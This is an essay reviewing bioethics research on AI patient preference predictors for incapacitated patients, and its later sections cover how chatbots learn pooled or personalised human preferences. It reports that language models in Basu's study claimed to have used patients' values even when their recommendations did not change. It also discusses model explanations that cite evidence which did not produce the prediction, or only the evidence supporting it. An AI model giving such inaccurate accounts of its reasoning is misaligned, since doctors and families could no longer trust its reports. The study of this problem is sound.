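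Suppose an algorithm uses Jane's religious upbringing to predict what she would want in a complicated case she has never considered. John sees nothing disrespectful in this, because Jane might happily use the same algorithm to find out what she thinks. He would object if the algorithm reached the same correct answer from her age, because Jane never thinks of herself or her decisions in terms of her age.

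So John objects to most PPPs because they would mix characteristics that Jane would endorse with others that she wouldn't, not because they use statistics. He compares this to choosing a birthday present. Amazon may be more likely than his son to work out what he wants, but he might still prefer his son to choose by trying to think as he does. He also accepts that giving patients the treatment they want is part of respecting their autonomy, so there may be good reasons to use even a PPP that relies on age.

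Defenders of the PPP reply that he has confused reasons with evidence. A PPP that uses Jane's age treats being 80 as a sign that she would probably refuse a ventilator, not as a reason to refuse one. They also argue that respecting her autonomy is about how her own life goes, which includes whether she has a breathing tube but not her surrogate's grounds for choosing it. They imagine a game show in which a couple wins a million dollars if one of them correctly guesses all of the other's treatment preferences. Nearly everyone would want their spouse to use whatever method was most likely to work.

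The distinction between reasons and evidence is sound, but John could accept it and still think it disrespectful to work out Jane's wishes in terms she would reject. The game show example doesn't refute him, because the prize depends only on correct answers. The birthday present example is also a poor guide to medicine, because a father values his son's effort as part of the present, and a bad present does little harm. If Jane's son chose a ventilator that she would have hated, the fact that he had been thinking about her faith would do little to make up for it.

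Suppose relatives who reason as the patient would are right about 70 patients in 100, and a PPP that uses age is right about 80. Relying on the relatives alone would mean ten more wrong decisions, and few patients would accept that just to have the prediction follow their own reasons. If the two methods were equally accurate, John's argument would be a good reason to prefer the relatives.

There is also a practical case for following the patient's own reasons, and it doesn't depend on any view about respect. The home-town program can't detect that a patient has changed her mind, and testing it in a town where hardly anyone leaves the congregation would barely reveal the problem.

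### Does the predictor have to understand her?

Two other critics, Gligorov and Randall, argue that a good prediction requires a mental model of the patient. As Earp and colleagues describe the argument, the predictor must be able to reconstruct the patient's beliefs, desires and fears about medical care, and how these affect one another.

Suppose a woman has refused hospice care three times because she is afraid of dying alone, wants her daughter near her, and believes that hospice care would mean leaving home. A predictor that used only her past refusals would predict a fourth. Someone who understood how her reasons fit together would expect her to accept a hospice nurse who visits her at home. She would still care about the same things, but she could now receive hospice care without leaving home.

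This is a strong argument against predicting from a bare list of preferences, but it doesn't show that the predictor must be human. Earp and colleagues respond that such critics may overestimate human surrogates, who often predict wrongly despite knowing the patient well. That is true, but it doesn't make mental models useless. A husband may have an excellent model of how his wife behaves at work and family dinners but very little idea how she would regard a feeding tube.

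Starke and Jox (2024) go further in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, arguing that respecting autonomy means understanding and applying the patient's personal reasoning, and that "rich relational and narrative experience" of the person makes this possible. They say accuracy can't be enough, because a decision could be accurate by pure chance. They also think only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy, since autonomy requires consciousness, subjectivity and free will.

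The point about chance is right, but it isn't enough to support their conclusion. If a coin toss happened to give S the treatment she wanted, nobody would say that the coin had respected her. But a coin is also unreliable, which alone is a good reason not to use one, whereas a method that is right about 95% of patients is not right by luck.

Understanding a patient also doesn't seem to require having lived with her, though that is a common way to learn how someone thinks. A court-appointed guardian who has never met the patient but spends a week reading her diaries and talking to her friends may understand her reasoning better than a brother who lived with her for years and never asked about it.

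Evidence about accuracy cannot refute the claim that only an autonomous agent can respect a patient. But the claim is more plausible when applied to the person deciding than to the evidence that person uses. A letter is not an autonomous agent, but a husband can read his wife's letter before deciding for her without respecting her any less. Starke and Jox anticipate this reply. They doubt that surrogates could realistically disregard a P4 proven to be more accurate, so the P4 would in effect decide. That may happen, but it isn't inevitable, since surrogates in Thiha and colleagues' small study made little use of a model that was more accurate than they were.

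Their most useful objection is that language models sometimes give opposite answers depending on how someone phrases the question. Nobody would accept a surrogate who was for or against life support depending on the wording. A model that does this fails to follow the patient's reasons, because the wording of a doctor's question was not one of them. Earp and colleagues concede the weakness but note that framing affects people's judgments too. Researchers can investigate this objection, unlike the claim about autonomous agents, by asking a model the same question in different ways.

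### Wishes without explanations

Earp and colleagues think that critics hold the P4 to a higher standard than they hold people. Suppose a surrogate who recently talked to the patient correctly reports what the patient would want, but doesn't know why. Most people wouldn't think it disrespectful to follow that report, so Earp and colleagues question why a P4 should have to appreciate the patient's reasons.

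This is a good answer to the claim that the predictor must understand the patient, but it doesn't show that her reasons are irrelevant. She has already weighed them, and the surrogate is passing on her conclusion. If she had left her faith before the conversation, she would have said something different, and the surrogate would have reported that instead. The report therefore follows her reasons even though the surrogate doesn't know them. A P4 with no such statement has to reach the conclusion itself, so it matters whether it relies on what she would have relied on.

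Earp and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grandfather who has a definite wish about treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his full cognitive and emotional capacities. His family can respect that wish without knowing his reason for it.

Suppose he wished to refuse treatment, but his situation is now slightly different, and his doctors give him a 40% chance of full recovery after two years in a nursing home. He would probably accept those odds if he was afraid of never recognising his family again, but he might not if he was worried about exhausting his wife. His stated wish doesn't cover this case, and his family can extend it only by working out his reasons for it.

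Another reply is that patients often find it hard to explain their preferences, and some preferences don't come from reasons anyone could put into words. Earp and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to expect a surrogate or a P4 to appreciate such reasons.

Still, a person's choices can depend on something she can't explain. A patient may not know why she refuses some treatments, yet always refuse those that would leave her dependent on others and accept those that would only hurt. A model that learned this pattern would base its predictions on what matters to her. The reply works best for a patient whose choices have no such pattern, but she may have no settled preference to predict.

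### Can a model show what its prediction is based on?

The P4's proponents also hope it could cite evidence for humans to check. Their example is a 1990 email from a man to a friend whose father could no longer communicate because of a stroke. The man wrote that this saddened him and that he would not want doctors to prolong his own life in that condition. A P4 could cite the email as the reason for predicting that he would refuse life support. Earp and colleagues call the email relevant but not decisive, and want people to judge it in light of everything else they know about him.

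A generated explanation may not describe what produced the prediction. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, by producing words that are likely to come next. The model might predict refusal because most men of his age would refuse, and then mention the email because it supports that answer. The email would be real and relevant, but the prediction would have been the same without it.

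The developers can test this by deleting the email and asking the model again. If the predicted chance of refusal drops from 85% to 60%, the email affected the prediction. If it stays at 85%, the email may have been irrelevant, or the man may have said the same thing in several other messages. To tell which, the developers would have to delete the email and all of those messages together.

Removing an email to see whether the prediction changes is easy if the messages are in the prompt. It is much harder with fine-tuning, because the developers would have to retrain the model without that email. Earp and colleagues suggest pairing the P4 with a program such as LIME, which changes parts of an input and records how the output changes. That would be better evidence than the model's own account. But after fine-tuning, the emails are no longer part of the input, so LIME could show which words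 in the doctor's question affected the prediction but not which emails did. This is a good reason to keep the personal material in the prompt if families are to check the basis of a prediction.

An unfaithful explanation can still help a family by leading them to an email they had forgotten. But the family might count the same evidence twice. If the prediction came mainly from the email, the prediction and the email together are little stronger as evidence than the email alone. If the prediction came from something else, the email doesn't show that the model's method is sound. A model could also cite the one message that supports its answer and leave out three that don't. Marchegiani's retriever avoids this by looking for statements on both sides.

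### What happens when patients state their values

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, compared language models' stated use of patients' values with how much the models' recommendations changed. He produced 22 short cases from 98,759 anonymised notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and used two of the cases. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

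Each case appeared once with no stated preferences and 12 times with a single added statement. The statements covered six topics, with two opposing views on each. For example, one patient said that "quality of life matters more than length of life", and another wanted to live as long as possible even if the side effects were severe. The other topics were risk, cost, the burden of treatment, natural remedies, and how much the patient wanted to decide for herself.

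Four models each gave a recommendation for every version, which made 104 trials. They also rated how aggressive their recommendation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and answered yes or no to whether the patient's values had influenced it. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu had decided beforehand whether the rating should go up or down.

| Model | Average rating with no stated values | Average change after a statement | Statements with a change in the expected direction | Trials in which the model reported that values influenced its recommendation |
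|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 | 95% |

The average changes are between 13% and 27% of the four-point range. Basu also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit his own index. He concludes that models can refer to a patient's values without adjusting their recommendations to match.

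GPT-5.2 is the clearest example. The results for each statement imply that its rating did not change in at least 11 of the 24 trials with a stated value, yet its output described the values as having influenced all 24 recommendations.

Those reports may have been true. A recommendation can change without becoming more or less aggressive, for instance if the model suggests a cheaper drug or explains more options. But if a model nearly always answers yes, its answers can't help a doctor tell which recommendations followed the patient's values. The models had also been instructed to integrate any values the patient stated, which made yes the obvious answer.

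Asking for a fuller explanation made little difference. Basu tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2, using only the patient with chest discomfort. One told the model to list the patient's values and explain how each had affected the decision. With that prompt, the total change across the 12 statements fell from eight points to seven, which is not an improvement, though the drop is too small to mean much. Another prompt had the model score each option against the patient's values, and a third had it state its own default leanings first. Each of these raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four to five out of eight. None of the six prompts had a statistically significant effect.

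### What this kind of test can show

Basu's method is the right way to find out whether a model responds to reasons. Like the example of the Witness, it changes one thing the patient cares about, keeps everything else about her the same, and tests whether the answer changes. An accuracy score can't show this, because it doesn't distinguish a program that uses her faith from one that uses her home town.

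The results are only a rough guide because Basu used two cases, ran each version once per model, and had the models rate their own recommendations. He ran the tests in February 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

The scale also limited some of the changes. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so their ratings could rise by three points but fall by only one. Both changed by an average of two points when the patient wanted to live as long as possible. When the patient put quality of life first, Claude's rating changed by half a point and Gemini's didn't change at all. The limited scale could explain at least part of this difference, which looks like a bias towards aggressive treatment.

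A bigger change in a model's ratings is not always better. Someone with chest pain may need the same urgent test whether she is cautious or willing to take risks. DeepSeek-R1's ratings changed the most and always in the expected direction, which could mean that it accounted for the patient's values best or that it gave too much weight to a single sentence. The study had no patients or independent doctors judge the recommendations, so we can't tell which.

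The models in this study received each value in one plain sentence, while a P4 would have to find it in years of messages about other things. The models also recommended treatment rather than predicting a choice, so there was no patient's answer to compare with theirs. A model could respond sensibly to every statement and still be wrong about what a particular patient would want.

Researchers could get closer by rewriting a volunteer's messages, as in the test for naked statistics, and also asking her what she would choose. One version might remove every sign of her faith and another might change only her home town, and she would say what she would want if she lost her faith or moved. A P4 that follows her reasons should change its prediction when she says her answer would change, and not otherwise. People are not always good at imagining themselves with different beliefs, so her answers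 would be an imperfect standard, but they would at least come from her rather than from a researcher's view of what someone like her ought to want.

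## Who decides whether a prediction is used, and how much it counts?

A doctor who correctly predicts that a conscious patient will agree to an operation still has to ask her permission, however good his record of predictions. Nobody can ask S about tube feeding, so her doctors need another source of permission. Bioethicists disagree about whether a prediction of her wishes could be one.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A PPP or a P4 can help only with the question.

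### A correct prediction is not a decision

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, rejects two assumptions behind the P4. One is that a better substituted judgment can respect the autonomy of someone who has lost capacity. The other is that respecting autonomy just means giving people the treatment they would have preferred. He argues that treating a decision as a person's own when she did not make it causes problems for ordinary medical practice. For example, if an accurate prediction counted as a patient's own decision, it would be hard to explain why doctors must ask patients who are awake.

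In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for ranking an advance directive above a prediction. First, a directive is usually better evidence, because it states a wish that the patient formed and expressed. Second, drawing on the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, they argue that someone who signs a directive is exercising control over her future care as well as providing evidence of what she wants. Suppose S had messaged a friend that she would refuse tube feeding, and a P4 trained on that message was 99% sure she would. Her doctors might know her wishes as well as if she had signed a directive, but she would not have instructed anyone.

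Earp and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, agree that autonomy involves more than satisfied preferences, but they think people can respect it to different degrees. Following a directive respects it more fully than following an inferred wish, but following an inferred wish is still better than ignoring what the patient would have wanted. Substituted judgment already depends on this view, because S's husband is also acting on an inference when he works out her wishes from things she said at home.

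This is a fair defence of using inferences, but the husband also has authority that the P4 lacks. The law gives it to him, or S could have given it to him by naming him as her surrogate. Annoni's argument is therefore a strong objection to letting a P4 make the decision, but a much weaker one to letting the husband consult it. Funer and Hempeler mention a proposal that, when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate, an accurate algorithm should have the authority to decide instead of relatives. Accuracy alone can't justify that, because it doesn't show who is entitled to act on the prediction.

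Patients could grant the authority themselves. Even if S had no opinion about tube feeding, she might have signed a form asking her doctors to follow a P4, just as she might have named her husband to decide for her. Earp and colleagues say that if the patient is known to have wanted a P4, the presumption should be to use it.

### Permission to make the inference

The philosopher Jakob Mainz objects that the PPP may violate a patient's second-order preferences. If S would have hated a computer drawing conclusions from her age and sex, her doctors should not use a PPP. If she would have hated a program reading her messages, they should not use most versions of the P4. A P4 built on population data could violate both preferences.

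Earp and colleagues propose asking people beforehand which sources they would allow. S could have permitted her health records and a questionnaire, excluded her private messages, and allowed survey data only if nothing else was available. In the original proposal, patients' wishes could also affect how much each source counts. A hospital could run the model on its own computers so that no outside company received S's data.

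Such a form largely answers Mainz's objection for anyone who completes it, because it records their second-order preference. It may also be easier to complete than a directive. A healthy 26-year-old may have no idea what she would want after six months in a vegetative state, but she probably knows whether she would mind someone searching her emails. However, she can't consent for her friends, whose messages may be among those emails.

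S gave no such permission. For cases like hers, Earp and colleagues suggest either asking a surrogate to consent or using only public material, such as blog posts. Neither works well here. If her husband chooses the sources, he could allow the ones he expects to support him, and her parents would have good reason to distrust the result. Even if he is scrupulous, he also has to predict what S would have allowed, perhaps with even less evidence. Using only public material is less intrusive, but Earp and colleagues accept that it may make the model less accurate.

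A reasonable rule would be to start with the least private material likely to answer the question, and to use more private material only if that doesn't answer it. Even this rule involves a guess about S, since she might have cared much more about getting the right treatment than about her privacy.

### What patients, relatives and doctors say

When nobody asked the patient, surveys can at least indicate what most people would accept. In a survey of 1,169 patients by Wendler and colleagues, reported by Refolo and colleagues, 78.9% said they would want a PPP to be part of the decision-making if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% said they would not. Supporters hoped it would make them more likely to get the treatment they wanted, or make things easier for their relatives.

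About 60% of the patients approached completed the survey, and those who didn't may have been less keen on a PPP. The question was about including a PPP in the process, so people who said yes may not have wanted it to make the decision. The survey covered predictions based on similar patients, so we can't tell from it whether people would let a model read their messages. If a hospital used a PPP for everyone because most people approve, it would go against the wishes of about one patient in seven.

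Some people care more about who decides than about the result. In the study of patients' priorities by Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after the researchers told them that relatives often do not know a patient's wishes. A more accurate predictor would not give these patients the family involvement they most want, and a hospital that used one to overrule their relatives would deny them that involvement.

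For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for an incapacitated patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of a patient preference predictor (PPP). The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's likely choice. A common view was that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. This view conflicts with substituted judgment and suggests that some surrogates would welcome a prediction without feeling bound by it. Some interviewees also feared that hospitals would use a PPP to deny patients expensive care.

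Doctors were more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany. The doctors imagined hospital software that predicts a patient's preferences from the medical record when there is no valid directive and the patient's wishes are largely unknown. They were wary of the idea but did not reject it. When asked to describe the risks in their own words, 146 mentioned dehumanised decisions, 55 too much reliance on the program and 46 wrong predictions. When asked about benefits, 122 mentioned speed and 88 objectivity.

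These counts show which worries came to doctors' minds, not how many doctors would agree with each one if asked directly. One doctor wrote that many healthy people can't imagine living with a disability, while people with disabilities often report a good quality of life and want full treatment. A PPP trained mostly on healthy people's answers could therefore recommend withholding treatment from disabled patients who want it.

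No survey about the P4 appears to have been published. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues said that results on how accurate it would have to be for patients and relatives to use it were forthcoming. The nearest evidence is *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a study of 21 members of hospital advisory councils for patients and families. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, their average rating for letting AI make treatment decisions autonomously was 1.38. The group was small, highly educated and 95% white. The question was also not about incapacitated patients, and someone who would never let a computer overrule her might still prefer a computer to a doctor who knows nothing about her when she can't decide for herself.

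### An AI proxy that people trained themselves

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) let people try out an AI proxy before asking what role it should have. Their prototype, ACPAgent, ran on GPT-4o. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained it to make decisions about CPR for them. All had experienced serious illness, themselves or in someone close to them, and six could not name anyone they trusted to act for them.

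Participants first chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to having weeks to live while relatives disagreed about CPR. For each, they said whether they would want CPR, read ACPAgent's recommendation and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. Their comments went into the prompt for the next scenario, so the training involved no fine-tuning.

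Participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of the 75 cases, or 86.7%. NUS Medicine gives the same figure for its early prototype, so it probably comes from this study. But according to the table of individual decisions, ACPAgent's recommendation matched the participant's own first answer in only 56 cases, or 75%. In the other nine agreements, the participant first chose the opposite, then accepted the recommendation after reading the reasons for it.

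Even the 75% is barely better than predictions from group data would have been. Predicting the majority's answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices (about 71%), although that rule has an advantage because the majority comes from the same 15 people.

The nine reversals are nearly half of the 19 initial disagreements. Some may have been real improvements. One participant said the program gave her words for feelings she did not know how to express. In other cases, participants may have given way to a fluent argument. The researchers could have learned more by repeating the questions a few weeks later without showing the recommendations.

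In the discussions afterwards, participants described four possible roles. ACPAgent could help people work out their preferences, let them practise difficult decisions, act as a legal proxy, or act as a proxy whose decisions need human approval. Participants moved between these roles as they talked, so the study can't show which most of them preferred.

Participants who wanted ACPAgent to be a legal proxy mainly distrusted what other people would do. One woman preferred it to relatives who would want her to live no matter what, and to doctors who she believed had to attempt CPR. A man remembered panicking as his mother was dying and telling the doctor the wrong thing, although she had wanted a quiet death. A program would not panic. But doctors in Singapore do not have to follow a care plan or an appointed proxy's instructions about resuscitation, so even a human proxy lacks the authority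 that some participants wanted to give ACPAgent.

Others insisted that people be involved. One participant would trust only a doctor, and another wanted someone to witness the training. A third expected that families would want the doctor to consult them, no matter what the patient had recorded.

Another woman chose CPR in most of the scenarios, although she knew it rarely works, because she wanted her children to know that they had tried. A model that predicted her wishes from the chance of survival would probably get them wrong, and so might a doctor who thought that forgoing CPR would be easier on her family.

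### How accurate is accurate enough?

The accuracy a predictor needs depends on what people do with its answer and what they would do without it.

| Use | Who has the last word | What the predictor has to improve on |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a surrogate | The surrogate | The surrogate deciding without it |
| Tie-breaker between relatives | The surrogate, unless the relatives agree beforehand to accept the result | Other ways to settle the cases that divide families |
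| Guide for a patient with no surrogate | The doctors | A decision based on clinical interests alone |
| Draft directive | The patient | A form that she fills in without help |

In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that a P4 need only be "somewhat more accurate" than surrogates to be useful. Ballantyne and Style replied that this ignores the cost of building, regulating and protecting such a system. The cost matters, but advice can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the person receiving it.

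Suppose a husband and a P4 are each right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 58% of the time, and when they do, they will be right 84% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The husband's overall accuracy is still 70%, but he knows which decisions are fairly safe and which to discuss with other people who knew his wife. This benefit shrinks if he and the P4 both tend to predict what most people want, because they will make the same mistakes.

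A hospital could also treat the prediction as a default. Funer and Hempeler describe two versions of this proposal from Rid and Wendler. The surrogate can override a weak default simply by objecting, but can override a strong default only with a compelling reason to think that the prediction contradicts the patient's values. If the predictor is right 80% of the time and the husband 70%, the predictor will be right in 63% of their disagreements. But if he is right 90% of the time about things he and his wife discussed in detail, as he might be, the predictor will be right in only 31% of their disagreements about those things. A strong default is therefore reasonable only if his account of those conversations is enough to override it.

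Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a P4 should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to settle disputes among them. This standard may be too strict. If S's husband and her parents are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, each side will be right in only half of the cases where they disagree. A P4 that was also right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent of theirs, would side with the correct party in 70% of those cases. But families tend to disagree about hard cases, and a P4 with 70% accuracy overall might be right only half the time on those, so researchers would have to test it on questions that divide relatives.

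A patient with no surrogate may have the most to gain from a prediction, as Jardas and colleagues argue, but she also has nobody to notice a mistake, consent to a search of her messages, or object if the hospital has a financial reason to stop treatment. Unless she gave permission beforehand, a PPP would be easier to justify than a P4. Someone independent of the hospital's budget should review any prediction that a patient would want treatment withdrawn.

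### Drafts that the patient can correct

A draft directive avoids the problem of authority because the patient approves it while she still has capacity. Funer and Hempeler discuss a "resuscitation decision algorithm" that would show the user what percentage of people like her would choose CPR if the chance of surviving to leave hospital were above 30%. She would then decide for herself. A P4 could also fill in the directive for her to check.

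The draft does not have to be very accurate if the patient reliably corrects it, but the nine reversals in the ACPAgent study suggest that she may not. If those participants had been given a form that was already filled in, they would never have given a first answer, and nobody could have counted the changes. It would be safer to follow ACPAgent's order, in which the patient answers first and then sees the prediction. Any difference between her answer and the prediction would be useful to discuss with her doctor.

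Mertes, another critic of the P4, thinks ordinary directives would serve the same purpose more efficiently. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of encouraging people to complete directives have had limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning affects treatment decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. This is a serious problem for directives, including those drafted by a P4. A draft might persuade more people to complete a directive, but doctors would still have to find the document and apply it to the situation at hand.

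### Would predictions help families or burden them?

Annoni does not think his argument rules out a P4. He suggests that other benefits could justify one, including honouring what was distinctive about the patient and easing the burden on surrogates. That relief would matter a great deal, because surrogates often feel guilty about their decisions and doubt that they were right. Earp and colleagues give the example of an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and now has to decide for that parent. A prediction based on the parent's own words might make it easier for the child to act as surrogate.

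A prediction could also make the decision harder. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that a direct, numerical answer would be psychologically hard to resist. Rahimzadeh expects that relatives who disagree with it would feel they had to prove their case. Earp and colleagues respond that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and could choose not to look at the prediction. But once the hospital has offered one, refusing to look may seem like an admission that the family isn't trying to follow the patient's wishes. A husband who goes against the prediction may also wonder for years whether it was right.

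Earp and colleagues see a possible benefit when a surrogate disagrees with a prediction. A surrogate who has to explain why he disagrees might realise that he is thinking about money, or about his own fear of losing the patient. That could lead to a better decision, but it is painful to discover at the bedside, and Earp and colleagues accept that the conflict could add to the stress.

It is also uncertain how much people would rely on a prediction. The surrogates in Thiha and colleagues' small study made little use of a more accurate model. ACPAgent's users, however, often changed their answers to match its recommendation, even though they were being asked what they themselves wanted. One of the German doctors expected the program to give people a false sense of security and a troubled conscience later.

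Tests with hypothetical scenarios can't show whether predictions reduce families' distress and regret, because nobody in them has to live with the decision. A trial could offer predictions to a randomly chosen group of families facing a real decision, then compare their distress and regret with other families' several months later. If the predictions reduced neither, relief for families could not justify using a P4, however well its predictions matched volunteers' answers.

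## What follows for AI systems that learn human values?

Chatbot developers also train their systems on people's choices, usually pooling the choices of many people into one model. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

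The reward model uses the same choice formula as for patients, with scores in place of utilities and k set to 1. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The formula predicts that split when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 90% preferred A, the gap would be about 2.2. A system that maximises the score gives everyone A in both cases, so with the 60/40 split, 40% of users get the answer they like less.

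A PPP also uses many people's answers to predict what one person wants, but it would take account of the patient's age, religion and attitudes. A standard reward model receives only the request and the answer, so it is more like the 2007 rule, which made the same prediction for every patient in the same condition. A PPP would also show the family a probability of 60%, while the chatbot's user sees only A.

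In practice, developers penalise the chatbot for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which can preserve some of the disagreement. If it initially gave A and B equally often, it would give A 60% of the time with a penalty strength of 1, and 98% of the time with a strength of 0.1.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a system that always gives the top-scoring answer cannot represent a lack of consensus, and proposes giving answers in proportion to the population's preferences. But if the chatbot gave A to a random 60% of users and B to the rest, only 52% would get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if everyone got A. Proportional answers spread the disappointment more evenly, but the system still has no information about which users prefer B.

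### Hidden context

A score gap of 0.41 between A and B fits two different populations. In one, everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time. In the other, 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. The data from both look the same unless someone records who made each comparison. Giving everyone A is reasonable for the first population, but it gives 40% of the second the option they don't want.

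*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who is choosing or what standard they are judging by. The paper proves that when context is hidden, a pooled model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

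This rule doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people like red best, then green, then blue. Three others like blue best, then red, then green. If a colour gets a point each time someone prefers it to another colour, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A pooled model would therefore favour red, although most people like blue best. Without green, which is nobody's favourite, blue would beat red by three to two. So the developers' choice of which answers to include can change what a pooled model learns.

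Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop to 4 points and blue would win with 6.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to say less about the grants. Suppose that mentioning them lowers the utility of the 80% who are well off by 1 unit each and raises that of the other 20% by 20 units each. Mentioning the grants would then raise average utility by 3.2 units, even though the chatbot has learned to say less about them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always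 recover average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Rid and Wendler's planned survey would avoid part of this problem by asking people how strongly they feel.

Later work has mostly extended this result. Some developers now train chatbots directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this does not settle whose preferences count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every such training method is in effect a rule for making collective decisions, so none is neutral. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that real data are sparse and models must generalise across requests, which makes it hard to tell what rule a chatbot follows.

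As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range would be a good reason for the chatbot to ask what the user wants. But the range can't show whether users disagree with each other or are each undecided.

### A few numbers for each user

If developers know who made each comparison, they can fit a reward model that varies from person to person. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared model to score every answer on several dimensions, and gives each user a weight for each dimension. Suppose answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B on detail and 1 point lower on warmth. For a user with weights of 0.7 on detail and 0.3 on warmth, A is ahead by 1.1 points, and the formula gives a 75% chance that she prefers it. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A is behind by 0.4 points, and the chance is 40%. The dimensions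 are learned from everybody's data, so a new user's comparisons only have to determine her weights.

Other researchers have changed how the weights are learned. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, splits the weights into a population average and a personal deviation, and pulls the deviation towards zero, much as the weighting formula for shrinkage does. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, look for starting weights that adapt quickly to a new user after a few comparisons. They also give more influence in training to users whose preferences are hard to learn, which might help the unusual people whom shrinkage serves badly. *P-GenRM* (2026) draws on groups of similar users when a user has given little feedback, so for a new user it works rather like a PPP.

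Bose and colleagues reported that personal weights made predictions much more accurate on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. Given about four comparisons from each of 643 new users, their model predicted those users' further choices with 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for a pooled model.

That result now looks unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code mistakenly stored the preferred answer as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. When they corrected this error, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than that of the underlying general-purpose reward model. They add that the error had also affected the published figures,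 according to private correspondence with Bose and colleagues.

Eldagla and colleagues then tested their own method, which separates what users share from how each user differs. One test used 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, who had typically made about 225 comparisons each. The method's accuracy was about 67%, 3 percentage points higher than the general-purpose reward model's. But removing every user's personal deviation changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the gain came from what users shared.

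For 60 new users, personal weights learned from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons never beat the population's weights. With five comparisons, the personal weights were about 1.2 points less accurate. Personal weights gave no reliable gain in PRISM either.

The method can find individual differences if they are large enough. When Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users who often wanted opposite things, predictions based on a user's own data were 91% accurate, compared with 52% for a single model of everyone. The method also detected strong opposing preferences they had added to the PRISM data. It could still have missed differences that were weaker or that its representation of the answers doesn't capture, and Eldagla and colleagues don't claim that real users have no individual preferences.

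### Do people prefer a chatbot trained for them?

Predicting people's old choices tests only indirectly whether they would like the resulting system. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model. The researchers had fine-tuned the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings with a small set of learned numbers for each user. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt. PRISM averages about 46 ratings per person.

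| Chatbot | How often participants preferred its first answer | Average rating after a full conversation, compared with the generic model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from pooled training, and personalisation added only about 1.5 points. When participants ranked the chatbots after full conversations, the two fine-tuned ones did not differ statistically significantly. This may be because people agree a good deal about what makes a good answer. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that a pooled model may already be partly personal, because people with different preferences tend to ask about different things.

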